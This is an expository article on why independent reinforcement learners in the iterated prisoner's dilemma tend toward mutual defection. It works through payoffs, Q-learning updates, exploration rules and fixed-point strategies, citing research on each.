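# Mutual defection among independent learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

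## What is the game, and what are the learners?

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners that gave the game its name. In the iterated version, the same two players play repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. Economists use it to study cartels, biologists to study cooperation among animals, and computer scientists to test learning algorithms, including reinforcement learners, which are programs that adjust their behaviour by trial and error based on a numerical reward after each action. When two reinforcement learners play the iterated game, each for its own reward, they often end up betraying each other in every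 round, which leaves both worse off than if neither did.

### One round

Both players choose at the same time to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector receives the temptation payoff T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. Two cooperators each receive the reward R, and two defectors each receive the punishment P. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. The table uses the standard example values, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and lists the row player's payoff first.

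| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (0, 5) |
| Defect | T, S (5, 0) | P, P (1, 1) |

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) tested several learning algorithms on these payoffs. A second example raises R to 4 and keeps the other three payoffs the same, so a player gains less by defecting against a cooperator.

In a single round defection is dominant, meaning it pays more whatever the other player does. With the standard payoffs, defecting pays 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, a gain of T − R = 2, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, a gain of P − S = 1. A player who expects the other to cooperate with probability p therefore gains p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S) by defecting. This is 1 + p with the standard payoffs and exactly 1 with the milder ones, so no belief about the other player makes cooperation the better choice. Mutual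 defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. It gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3, or 4 with the milder payoffs.

*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) adds the common condition 2R > T + S for the iterated game. Without it, two players could earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. Both examples meet the condition, since T + S is 5 in both and 2R is 6 in one and 8 in the other.

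### Many rounds

In theory, if both players know which round is the last, they defect in every round, so cooperation requires a game with no known last round. Both defect in the last round because nobody can retaliate afterward. Their choices in the round before it then can't affect the last round, so they defect there as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

The usual way to model a game with no fixed end is to let it continue after each round with a fixed probability γ. At γ = 0.9, it lasts 1/(1 − γ) = 10 rounds on average. A reward k rounds ahead has weight γ^k, because the game reaches that round only with that probability. A learner that never expects the game to stop, but discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, applies the same weights, so the discount factor can be read as a continuation probability. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) mention this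 equivalence in a footnote to *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, but they refer to the probability that the game ends, where the arithmetic requires the probability that it continues.

Under either reading, a payoff of x in every round is worth x/(1 − γ) in total. With the standard payoffs and γ = 0.9, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 30 to each player and permanent mutual defection 10. If the other player cooperates until the first defection and defects forever after it, cooperating throughout still yields 30. Defecting at once yields 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 9 = 14. Two players who both follow this strategy are therefore in equilibrium and cooperate, since neither gains by deviating. With γ = 0.3, a player does better by defecting, which yields about 5.4 against 4.3 for cooperating, because later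 rounds add too little to the total to outweigh the immediate gain.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium when the game is repeated, whatever the value of γ. Against a player who always defects, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by P − S = 1 in the current round and brings no gain later. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) uses the folk theorem, a classical result on repeated games, to show that the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many Nash equilibria. Equilibrium theory can therefore identify the stable pairs of strategies, but it does not predict which of them two learners will reach. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that one has to study the dynamics of the learning algorithm itself.

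### Four strategies

Four strategies recur in the literature. Each depends on, at most, what both players did in the previous round. In the table, the first letter of each pair is the player's own last action and the second is the other player's. The final column assumes that two players with the same strategy have just cooperated and that one of them then defects once, by accident or as an experiment.

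| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Play from the single defection on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | DC, DD, DD, DD … |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | DC, DD, DD, DD … |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C | DC, DD, CC, CC … |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | DC, CD, DC, CD … |

The exercise is artificial for always defect, since two such players would not have been cooperating in the first place. Grim trigger turns a single defection into permanent mutual defection. Game theorists usually define it over the whole history of play. In Schaefer (2022), *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, it cooperates only if both players have always cooperated. The version in the table depends only on the previous round, so two such players can return to cooperation if both cooperate by accident in the same round.

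Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats an action that earned T or R and switches after P or S. If one of two cooperating Pavlov players defects once, that player earns T and defects again, while the other earns S and switches to defection. Both then earn P and return to cooperation after this one round of punishment. Whether one round is enough to deter a deliberate defector depends on the payoffs. A player who always defects can exploit Pavlov every second round, because Pavlov returns to cooperation after each DD.

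Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last action. If both players use it, a single defection makes them take turns defecting forever, each earning 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5 per round. Usui and Ueda point out that the player who is due to be punished would do better by cooperating from then on, since play would return to CC after one bad round.

Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift are all forms of reciprocity, in which a player's cooperation depends on the other player's cooperation and stops, at least for a time, after a defection.

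### The learning rule

The learners in question mostly use Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe as a simple way for agents to learn to act optimally in controlled Markovian domains. In a domain of this kind the current state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next. The learner keeps a table with one number, the Q-value, for each action in each state. A Q-value estimates the discounted reward that follows from taking that action in that state. After every round the learner changes a single entry, the one for the state s it was in and the action a it took:

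Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, s′ is its new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The bracket is a new estimate that combines the reward with the learner's highest current estimate for any of those actions. The learning rate α determines how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

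In state CC, where both players cooperated last round, a learner with the standard payoffs, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 might value cooperation at 24 and defection at 20. Suppose it tries defection, the other player cooperates, and it receives 5. If the better action in the new state, DC, has a value of 18, the new estimate is 5 + 0.9 × 18 = 21.2, and the entry for defection in CC rises from 20 to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 21.2 = 20.12. If the other player had also defected, the learner would have received 1 and moved to DD. With a best value of 12 there, the new estimate would be 11.8 and the same entry would fall to 19.18. Whether the entry rises or falls therefore depends on the other player's choice, for which the table has no column.

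Papers differ in how they scale rewards and update Q-values. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) multiplies all rewards by 1 − γ, which keeps every Q-value between S and T without changing the ranking of actions. At γ = 0.9, a value of 20 would appear as 2. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) uses Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that replaces the maximum with the average value of the next state under the learner's own behaviour, including its random moves.

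These random moves are necessary because a learner that always took the action with the higher Q-value might never find out what the other action is worth. Under the ε-greedy rule, the learner takes the higher-valued (greedy) action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the two actions at random. On average, half of these random picks are the greedy action, so the learner takes the other action with probability ε/2. At ε = 0.1, each player departs from its greedy action in 5% of rounds, and at least one player does so in about 10% of rounds. Bertrand and colleagues use ε for the probability of the non-greedy action itself, so their 0.1 corresponds to 0.2 here.

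The strategies a learner can play depend on its states. A memoryless learner has one state and two Q-values. Apart from exploration, it can only cooperate in every round or defect in every round, so always defect is the only one of the four strategies above that it can play. A memory-one learner takes the previous pair of actions as its state, which gives it four states, eight Q-values and sixteen possible deterministic strategies, including all four in the table. Two such learners can form 256 pairs of strategies. Bertrand and colleagues stress that if memoryless learners cooperate, the threat of retaliation cannot be the reason, because they have no means of retaliating.

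### What makes the learners independent

*A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the idea of an independent learner to work by Tan in 1993. Each independent learner runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Tan's agents pursued a joint reward, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each learner receives only its own payoff.

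Independent learners do not share a table of joint actions. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) compares independent Q-learning with a centralized version, in which a team keeps one table over all combinations of its members' actions and learns from their summed reward. Independent learners also do not model the other agent as a learner. They do not estimate its Q-values or predict how defecting now will change its behaviour a thousand rounds later. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) describes this as an assumption of bounded rationality and a major obstacle to cooperation.

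Definitions differ on whether an independent learner may observe the other player's actions. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) uses a stricter definition, in which independent learners use only their own action histories, so a memory-one learner is excluded. Bharadwaj and colleagues and Barfuss and Meylahn also call learners with one round of memory independent, and this wider definition is the useful one for the iterated game. Such a learner uses the other player's last action only to select which row of its table to consult.

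Shared-table self-play also involves two players and Q-learning, but the players are not independent learners. In the algorithm of Bertrand and colleagues, both players choose actions from the same Q-table, with the second player reading the state from its own side. As printed, the algorithm updates the table from the first player's move alone. If the table comes to rank cooperation above defection after mutual defection, both players switch in the same round (exploration aside) and earn 3 each. With two separate tables, one learner will usually switch first. It cooperates alone and earns 0, and the update lowers its estimate of cooperation. Results from shared-table self-play therefore may not hold for independent learners, and Bertrand and colleagues name this self-play assumption as the major limitation of their proofs.

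Independent learners also learn at the same time. Usui and Ueda have their players take turns instead. One learns its best strategy against a fixed opponent, and then the other does the same. This makes the mathematics tractable but removes a central difficulty of simultaneous learning, that the opponent changes while a player is learning.

### Three things called mutual defection

When a paper reports that learners defect, it may be describing a learned policy of always defect, in which the greedy action in the Q-table is D in every state. Players with this policy can still cooperate in a given round while they explore. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained pairs of independent Q-learners with one round of memory at ε = 0.5, and the learners arrived at always defect. At that exploration rate, two players with this policy each defect in 75% of rounds, so they both defect in about 56% of rounds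 and each earn an average of 1.69 per round. The payoff of 1 per round that the paper reports is what the learned policy earns once exploration stops.

It may also mean a frequent outcome across many training runs. Barfuss and Meylahn started 1,000 pairs of learners from random initial Q-values and counted how many were in each equilibrium as training went on. In this sense, 60% defection would mean that 600 pairs defect and 400 do something else.

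The third possibility is the share of time that one pair spends in mutual defection. This measure is needed when the learners never stop exploring and updating, because they keep moving from one pair of strategies to another. Meylahn and Schäfer followed such learners for 200 million rounds and recorded separately how long the pair held certain strategies and how often each of the four combinations of actions occurred. These two measurements can differ considerably. After an exploratory defection, two grim-trigger players may defect on each other for a long time, although both Q-tables still assign cooperation the higher value after mutual cooperation.

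### The puzzle

With the standard payoffs and γ = 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth three times as much to each player as permanent defection. A memory-one learner can represent strategies that cooperate and punish, and its update rule is designed to maximise only its own discounted reward. Yet when Bharadwaj and colleagues trained independent Q-learners under these conditions for 300,000 rounds with five random seeds, the learners came to defect in every state. Defection is common in such experiments but not universal. Barfuss and Meylahn report that studies disagree on whether independent learners cooperate without special algorithmic features. In their own simulations, up to 80% of pairs reached a cooperative equilibrium, and under some settings more did. An explanation of why reward-maximising learners end up with a third of the reward available to them must also allow for the pairs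 that cooperate.

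## Why do learners without memory defect?

When it isn't exploring, a memoryless learner chooses whichever of its two actions has the higher Q-value. Against an opponent with a fixed probability of cooperating, that action always ends up being defection. Against another learner it may not, because the two learners' choices can become correlated. Some pairs then cooperate for long stretches, even though neither player can retaliate.

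### A fixed opponent

If an opponent cooperates with probability p in every round, whatever the learner does, then with the standard payoffs defection earns an average of 1 + 4p per round and cooperation earns 3p. Defection therefore earns 1 + p more per round, the same advantage it has in a single round.

Patience does not change the ranking. A memoryless learner returns to the same state whichever action it took, so the discounted future in its update is the same for both. If M is the higher of its two Q-values, they settle around

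Q(D) = 1 + 4p + γM

Q(C) = 3p + γM

The term γM appears in both lines, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. An opponent that prefers defection and cooperates only when it explores has p = 0.05 at ε = 0.1. Against this opponent, Q(D) settles at 12 and Q(C) at 10.95 when γ = 0.9, and they settle at 120 and 118.95 when γ = 0.99. Defection leads by 1.05 in both cases. A learner with one round of memory can avoid this result because cooperating and defecting take it to different states with different values.

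When two learners both prefer defection, each faces an opponent that cooperates with probability p = 0.05, and the payoffs they experience reinforce the preference. When both prefer cooperation, p = 0.95 and defection's expected payoff is 1.95 higher than cooperation's. If both keep exploring, they will eventually discover this advantage, so their Q-values can't settle with cooperation ahead.

### Switching together

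This calculation uses the same p for both actions. But a Q-learner updates only one entry per round, so it estimates the two actions' payoffs from different rounds, and the opponent may behave differently in those rounds. Let p(C) be the opponent's cooperation rate in rounds when the learner cooperates, and p(D) its rate in rounds when the learner defects. Cooperation earns more on average if 3p(C) > 1 + 4p(D). If p(D) is 5%, any p(C) above 40% is enough. With the milder payoffs, p(C) has to exceed p(D) by more than 25 percentage points.

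Neither player can influence the other's choice in the same round, since they choose simultaneously and explore independently. The two rates differ because the learners' preferences tend to change at nearly the same time. The table shows two learners, A and B, with the standard payoffs, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. Both start with a slight preference for cooperation.

| Round | Play | A: Q(C) | A: Q(D) | B: Q(C) | B: Q(D) |
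|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 30.00 | 29.90 | 30.00 | 29.80 |
| 1 | A explores and defects, B cooperates | 30.00 | 30.11 | 29.70 | 29.80 |
| 2 | Both defect | 30.00 | 29.91 | 29.70 | 29.60 |
| 3 | Both cooperate | 30.00 | 29.91 | 29.70 | 29.60 |

In round 1, A receives 5, which lifts its value for defection above 30. B receives 0, and its value for cooperation drops below its value for defection. Both therefore defect in round 2. The payoff of 1 is too low to sustain either learner's value for defection, so both values fall and both learners return to cooperation. A's value for cooperation is still 30, because A has never cooperated while B defected and so has never received the payoff of 0.

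### The investment game

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found this pattern in simulations and worked out the mathematics behind it. In their game, two players each have two dollars and decide whether to put the money into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally whether or not they contributed. Investing counts as cooperation, so T = 2 + g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g, and a player always gains 2 − g by defecting. At g = 1.6, subtracting 1.6 from each payoff and multiplying by 2.5 gives 5, 4, 1 and 0, so the game is the milder example in different units. No value of g gives the standard payoffs, even after rescaling, because there the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does.

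The simulated learners used ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, and started with Q-values higher than any the game could sustain. They learned to defect when g was low, and when it was high they cooperated most of the time, with recurring, irregular spells of mutual defection.

To explain the cycles, Banchio and Mantegazza use a fluid approximation. It lets the learners play more and more often while each update shrinks in proportion, so that chance averages out and the Q-values follow differential equations. While both learners prefer cooperation, the equations for each of them are

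dQ(C)/dt = α(1 − ε/2) · [(1 − ε/2) · 2g + (ε/2) · g − (1 − γ)Q(C)]

dQ(D)/dt = α(ε/2) · [(1 − ε/2)(2 + g) + (ε/2) · 2 + γQ(C) − Q(D)]

Each bracket contains the action's average payoff against an opponent that mostly cooperates, plus the discounted future value, minus the current estimate. The factor in front reflects how often the learner takes the action. At ε = 0.1, this factor is 19 times larger for cooperation than for defection. When both learners prefer defection, the value of cooperation hardly changes instead, so it stays close to the level it reached while the other player was cooperating.

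Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-Learning Dynamics with Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, had already derived an idealised version of Q-learning for two-player, two-action games. ε-greedy exploration makes the mathematics difficult because behaviour changes abruptly when the two Q-values cross. According to Banchio and Mantegazza, Wunder and colleagues considered these crossing points but turned to simulation, whereas Banchio and Mantegazza's paper solves for the motion along the line where the values are equal.

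The solution assumes that both learners start with identical Q-values, which then stay identical. Mutual defection is always a resting point. A cooperative resting point also exists if the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). At ε = 0.1, this requires g above about 1.1. At g = 1.6 it exists for exploration rates below 50%, and at g = 1.8 for rates below about 67%. (According to one passage in the paper's discussion, exploration must be large enough, but the formal result and graph both require it to be small.) When both resting points exist, the learners' starting values determine which one they reach.

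At the cooperative resting point, Q(C) and Q(D) are equal. Joint cooperation lets Q(D) catch up, and joint defection pushes it down again, so the cycles of the simulation shrink to a single point. The paper's formula for the share of time spent preferring cooperation gives 98% at g = 1.6 and ε = 0.1, so the other player cooperates in about 95% of the rounds in which a learner cooperates and about 70% of those in which it defects. The milder payoffs require this gap of 25 points, and in those units both actions earn an average of 3.8. The learners correctly estimate what each action has earned, but they mistake that average for what the action would earn at any given moment, when defecting would in fact always bring 1 more.

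Banchio and Mantegazza confirm this explanation by changing the update. If each learner can work out what the other action would have earned in the same round, and updates both entries every time, then with the milder payoffs Q(D) − Q(C) moves towards 1 in every round, whatever the opponent does, and the learners end up defecting. The payoffs, the exploration rule and the lack of memory are unchanged, so the uneven updating must sustain the cooperation. They prove that learners who update both entries end up playing the dominant action in any game that has one, and apply the same reasoning to algorithms that learn to set prices above the competitive level.

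### Getting out of defection

In the fluid approximation, a pair that reaches mutual defection stays there, because in continuous time the learners never experiment at the same moment. In ordinary play they sometimes do, and the pair can then leave mutual defection. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, measured how often memoryless learners leave this way, using the payoffs T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = −0.5. Each pair started with a slight preference for defection and played 10,000 rounds. The table shows the share of pairs that left mutual defection at some point and the average payoff per round.

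| Learning rate | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0%, 1.00 | 0%, 1.00 | 0%, 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 6%, 1.03 | 20%, 1.06 | 86%, 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 27%, 1.11 | 92%, 1.16 | 100%, 1.07 |

With these payoffs, the average payoff minus 1 equals the share of rounds in which both players cooperate. The best combination Compte tried, a learning rate of 0.5 with ε = 0.075, gave an average of 1.18, so both players cooperated in only 18% of rounds. Faster learning and more exploration help a pair stop defecting, but they also end cooperation sooner.

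With the standard payoffs, slow learners keep defecting because they need several rounds of joint cooperation before they prefer it, and such rounds are rare. In lasting mutual defection with γ = 0.9 and hardly any exploration, Q(D) is 10 and Q(C) is 9. If only one learner tries cooperation, it earns 0 and its Q(C) stays at 9, while the other earns 5 and values defection more highly. If both try it in the same round, the update moves Q(C) towards 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. At α = 0.5, Q(C) rises to 10.5 and both learners prefer cooperation. At α = 0.1, it rises only to 9.3, and it takes four such joint attempts to pass 10. At ε = 0.1, the two learners try cooperation together about once in 400 rounds, whereas each tries it alone about once in 21, and every lone attempt pulls that learner's Q(C) back towards 9.

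Pairs that escape mutual defection rarely cooperate without interruption. Compte describes cooperation alternating with disorganized phases, in which one or both players defect in most rounds and each learner's two Q-values stay close together. A round of mutual defection lowers both learners' values for defection and so moves both towards cooperation. If only one defects, its value for defection rises while the other's value for cooperation falls, so both move towards defection. The two learners' preferences therefore always shift in the same direction, though by different amounts, and a disorganized phase tends to align them so that they can resume cooperation together. But if the phase lasts too long, mutual defection brings the Q-values close to the level of permanent defection, where another payoff of P no longer lowers the value of defecting. The pair then keeps defecting until both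 learners have experimented with cooperation at the same time often enough.

### The very long run

Economists use the concept of stochastic stability to determine whether cooperation or defection prevails in the long run. A state is stochastically stable if learners still spend a positive share of their time in it as experiments become vanishingly rare and the game goes on indefinitely. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, applies the concept to memoryless learners. The proof in Dolgopolov's 2021 working paper of the same title covers learners that consider only the current payoff. Without experiments, two such learners always settle into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Under ε-greedy exploration, a series of experiments by one player at a time is enough to end cooperation, and each experiment has a probability proportional to ε. Leaving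 the most durable state of mutual defection requires both players to experiment in the same round, which has a probability proportional to ε². As ε shrinks, simultaneous experiments become rarer much faster than single ones, so the learners spend almost all of their time in mutual defection.

The result depends on the exploration rule. Under the logit rule, also called softmax or Boltzmann exploration, the further an action's Q-value is below the best one, the less likely a learner is to try it. Defecting on a cooperator can then become rarer than the joint experiments that lead out of defection. For two identical learners, Dolgopolov finds that cooperation prevails if R − P is larger than a sum of terms 2(P − q). The sum has one term for each joint experiment needed to make cooperation the preferred action, and q is the value of cooperation just before that experiment.

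With the milder payoffs, R − P is 3. At α = 0.2 it takes two joint experiments, starting from q = 0 and q = 0.8. The sum is 2 + 0.4 = 2.4, which is below 3, so the learners end up cooperating. At α = 0.1 it takes three experiments and the sum is 3.68, which is above 3, so they end up defecting. The outcome changes at about α = 0.13. With the standard payoffs, defection prevails at any learning rate below one third, and above that the two outcomes tie. The condition doesn't depend on the temptation payoff T, although in ordinary game theory T makes defection attractive.

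Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, extend the ε-greedy result to learners that value the future. These learners also end up defecting in the long run, whatever the discount factor γ. In simulations of price competition, however, the time this takes grows faster than exponentially as γ rises. When a learner explores a poor action, the update credits that action with γ times the value of the best one, so its estimate recovers even though the action earned little. In the prisoner's dilemma, with very slow learning (α = 0.005) and rare exploration, convergence also took much longer as g rose and the gain from defecting shrank, but the learners ended in mutual defection even at g = 1.87, where that gain is slight.

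Xu and Zhao also tested the fluid approximation, measuring preferences over the last fifth of each run. According to the approximation, less exploration should make cooperation more common and possible at g barely above 1. When they cut ε from 0.1 to 0.00001, cooperation became less common at moderate values of g and appeared only from about g = 1.6, which corresponds to the milder payoffs. Reducing the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005 at this low ε should have brought the simulations closer to the theory, but cooperation then required g of about 1.8. The discount factor should have made no difference, but lowering it from 0.99 to 0.01 sharply reduced cooperation for g up to 1.6. This is because discounting adds the same amount to both Q-values only if they have time to settle, and these learners' Q-values never settled.

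Xu and Zhao attribute the mismatch to the assumption of symmetry. In the fluid approximation, two learners with identical starting values always receive identical average updates. Real learners' payoffs differ whenever one defects alone, and these differences can build up until the pair ends up in mutual defection. The two bodies of theory also take different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza let the learning rate shrink and keep exploration fixed, while both Dolgopolov and Xu and Zhao let exploration shrink and keep the learning rate fixed. Real learners have a finite learning rate, a finite exploration rate and a limited number of rounds, so neither limit is enough to determine how much they will cooperate. Based on these simulations, cooperation without memory is most likely when defecting gains little and the learners start with high Q-values.

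### Cooperation without punishment

Banchio and Mantegazza regard this cooperation as a form of collusion. They argue that an observer couldn't tell its outcomes from those of players who reward and punish each other but see each other's actions imperfectly. The example of A and B does look like punishment. One player defects alone, both defect for one round, and then both return to cooperation, just as two win-stay, lose-shift players would. The difference between learning and punishment becomes visible when a player that doesn't learn replaces one of the learners.

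A learner with the standard payoffs, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 starts with a value of 30 for cooperation and 20 for defection. Against a player who always defects, it cooperates for 41 rounds, exploration aside, and earns 0 in each before its value for cooperation falls below 20. B switched after a single defection only because its two values happened to lie 0.2 apart. Against a player who always cooperates, the same learner raises its value for defection each time it tries defecting. After 18 tries, or about 360 rounds at ε = 0.1, it switches to defection and keeps defecting, although the other player has never done so. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) shows more generally that a Q-learner that keeps exploring will detect and exploit a naively cooperative player. A policy that consists of a single action cannot reciprocate, because reciprocity requires the learner to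 keep cooperating with that player and to withdraw cooperation in response to a defection.

Memoryless learners also fail to respond to reciprocity. Compte paired a memoryless Q-learner with a fixed opponent that plays a loose form of tit-for-tat. The opponent has a 1% chance of starting to defect after each round in which the learner cooperates, and a 5% chance after each round in which the learner defects. Once defecting, it has a 5% chance per round of returning to cooperation, but only if the learner cooperates. With T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.5, a player who always cooperates would earn 1.75 per round. The Q-learner, starting while the opponent was defecting, earned between 1.07 and 1.26 across all the learning and exploration rates tested. Its defections prolonged the opponent's, but with a single state it could not connect the opponent's behavior to its own.

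## What can learners with one round of memory settle on?

With one round of memory, cooperation can have the higher Q-value even though defection gives a higher payoff in the current round. This depends on how the other player reacts, and the other player is learning too. Several papers therefore begin by working out which strategies two such learners could settle on.

### Fixed points

Suppose both learners play the same strategy, and one of them has the correct Q-values for playing against it. If the strategy's action has the higher Q-value in all four states, the strategy is a best reply to itself and the learner gains nothing by changing. Bertrand and colleagues call such a strategy a fixed point. Always cooperate is not a fixed point, because a learner facing it earns more by defecting in every state.

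The correct Q-values solve the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The right-hand side is the bracket from the Q-learning update. When it equals the current estimate, another round of play leaves the estimate unchanged. If the other player follows a fixed deterministic strategy and nobody explores, the state and the learner's action determine both the reward r and the next state s′. This gives eight equations, one for each entry in the table. Because of the maximum, the value of a deviation is calculated as if the learner plays as well as it can afterwards.

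Learners can also return to a fixed point after a small disturbance. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, prove this for the average behaviour of ε-greedy Q-learners with small learning rates, provided that the preferred action has a strictly higher estimated value in every state. If each estimate is off by less than half the smallest gap between the two actions' values, no preference changes. Each learner's opponent therefore behaves as before, and against an unchanging opponent the updates move the estimates back to their correct values. The same condition ensures stability for actor–critic learners, which adjust their action probabilities directly.

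### Sixteen candidates

Usui and Ueda tested each of the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies. They assumed that both players use the strategy. This determines what happens after every state and action, so they could solve the eight equations for the Q-values. They then checked whether those values rank the actions as the strategy requires. Their players learn in turns and stop changing strategy once both use one that passes the check.

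Win-stay, lose-shift passes with the milder payoffs and γ = 0.9. After CC or DD, the other player cooperates next. If the learner cooperates too, it earns 4 in every round, worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. If it defects, it earns 5, then 1 in the round of punishment, and 4 in every round after that, worth 5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 40 = 38.3. Cooperating is therefore worth 1.7 more.

After CD or DC, the other player is about to defect. If the learner also defects, it earns 1 and the pair then returns to cooperation, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 40 = 37. If it cooperates, it earns 0 and delays that return by a round, for a total of 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 40 = 33.3. The learner therefore does better by defecting, as win-stay, lose-shift requires.

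Under always defect, defection is worth 10 in every state, and cooperating once before returning to it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. T and R do not enter the calculation, so the table is the same for the standard payoffs. Here are the Q-values of both strategies and of grim trigger, for the milder payoffs and γ = 0.9:

| Last round | Win-stay, lose-shift: Q(C) | Q(D) | Grim trigger: Q(C) | Q(D) | Always defect: Q(C) | Q(D) |
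|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 40 | 38.3 | 40 | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| CD | 33.3 | 37 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| DC | 33.3 | 37 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| DD | 40 | 38.3 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Usui and Ueda found that these three are the only strategies that pass over a whole range of discount factors:

| Fixed point | Condition | Standard payoffs | Milder payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | None | Every γ | Every γ |
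| Grim trigger | γ > (T − R)/(T − P) | γ > 1/2 | γ > 1/4 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > (T − R)/(R − P) | Never | γ > 1/3 |

They ruled out the other thirteen case by case, but two general arguments rule them all out. The first applies to the eight strategies that act differently after CD and after DC. A learner's reward and next state depend only on what the two players do now, so the previous round matters only because the other player reacts to it. If the other player will take the same action in two states, each of the learner's actions has the same value in both, so a strict best reply must take the same action in both.

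When one player sees CD, the other sees DC. If both use the same strategy and it treats these states differently, one will cooperate next and the other will defect. For the strategy to be a best reply, defecting must be better when the other player cooperates, and cooperating must be better when the other defects. But after CC both players see the same state and take the same action, so each would do better by switching. The strategy therefore can't be a best reply in every state unless the two actions have exactly equal values.

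The second argument covers the other five, which treat CD and DC alike and cooperate in at least one state. With these strategies, a player who defects on a cooperator moves to DC instead of CC, and DC is worth at least as much, so defecting brings an immediate gain and no later loss. For example, two players who cooperate only after mutual defection would both defect after either DC or CC.

### The two thresholds

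Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift both deter defection by punishing it, but the punishment lasts longer under grim trigger. A player who defects on a cooperator gains T − R at once. Under win-stay, lose-shift, that player then earns P instead of R for one round, a loss worth γ(R − P) at the time of the decision. Under grim trigger, the loss recurs in every later round and is worth γ(R − P)/(1 − γ). Cooperation is better if the loss exceeds the gain, and rearranging this inequality gives the two conditions in the table.

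With the standard payoffs, a player who defects against win-stay, lose-shift gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next round, when the opponent punishes. Any discounting makes the loss smaller than the gain, so win-stay, lose-shift is not a fixed point for any γ below 1. At γ = 0.9, a single defection earns 5 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 30 = 30.2, against 30 for continued cooperation. Defecting in every round earns even more, about 31.1. Its payoffs alternate between 5 and 1, which averages 3 per round, the same as steady cooperation, but the discounted total is higher because the 5 comes first. Usui and Ueda give the general requirement as T + P < 2R, which fails here because both sides equal 6.

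Grim trigger is therefore the only cooperative fixed point with the standard payoffs. At γ = 0.9, its Q-value for cooperating after CC is 16 higher than its Q-value for defecting, a much wider margin than any in win-stay, lose-shift's table. In the other three states, however, grim trigger's Q-values are identical to those of always defect.

With the milder payoffs, defecting gains only 1 and a round of punishment lowers the payoff by 3, so win-stay, lose-shift becomes a fixed point when γ is above 1/3. Between 1/4 and 1/3, only the permanent punishment of grim trigger is severe enough to deter defection.

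Geng and colleagues derived the same classification for a donation game, in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. They find exactly three fixed points when exploration is rare: always defect, grim trigger if γ > c/b, and win-stay, lose-shift if γ > c/(b − c). With b = 4 and c = 1, adding 1 to every payoff gives the milder example, and the thresholds are again 1/4 and 1/3. Bertrand and colleagues give the correct condition for win-stay, lose-shift in their formal proposition, but a later sentence in their paper puts T − P in the numerator. This is probably a slip, since no γ below 1 could satisfy that version of the condition.

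### Why tit-for-tat fails

Tit-for-tat is one of the eight strategies that treat CD and DC differently. Suppose A and B both play it with the standard payoffs and γ = 0.9, and an accidental defection has left them taking turns to defect. B has just defected, so under tit-for-tat A defects next and B cooperates. If A does defect and both continue with tit-for-tat, A earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − 0.81) = 26.3. If A cooperates instead, both cooperate from then on, and A earns 3 in every round, worth 30.

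A could also defect once more and end the alternation later, but this is worth only 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. A learner in A's position therefore comes to prefer cooperation after CD, where tit-for-tat would defect.

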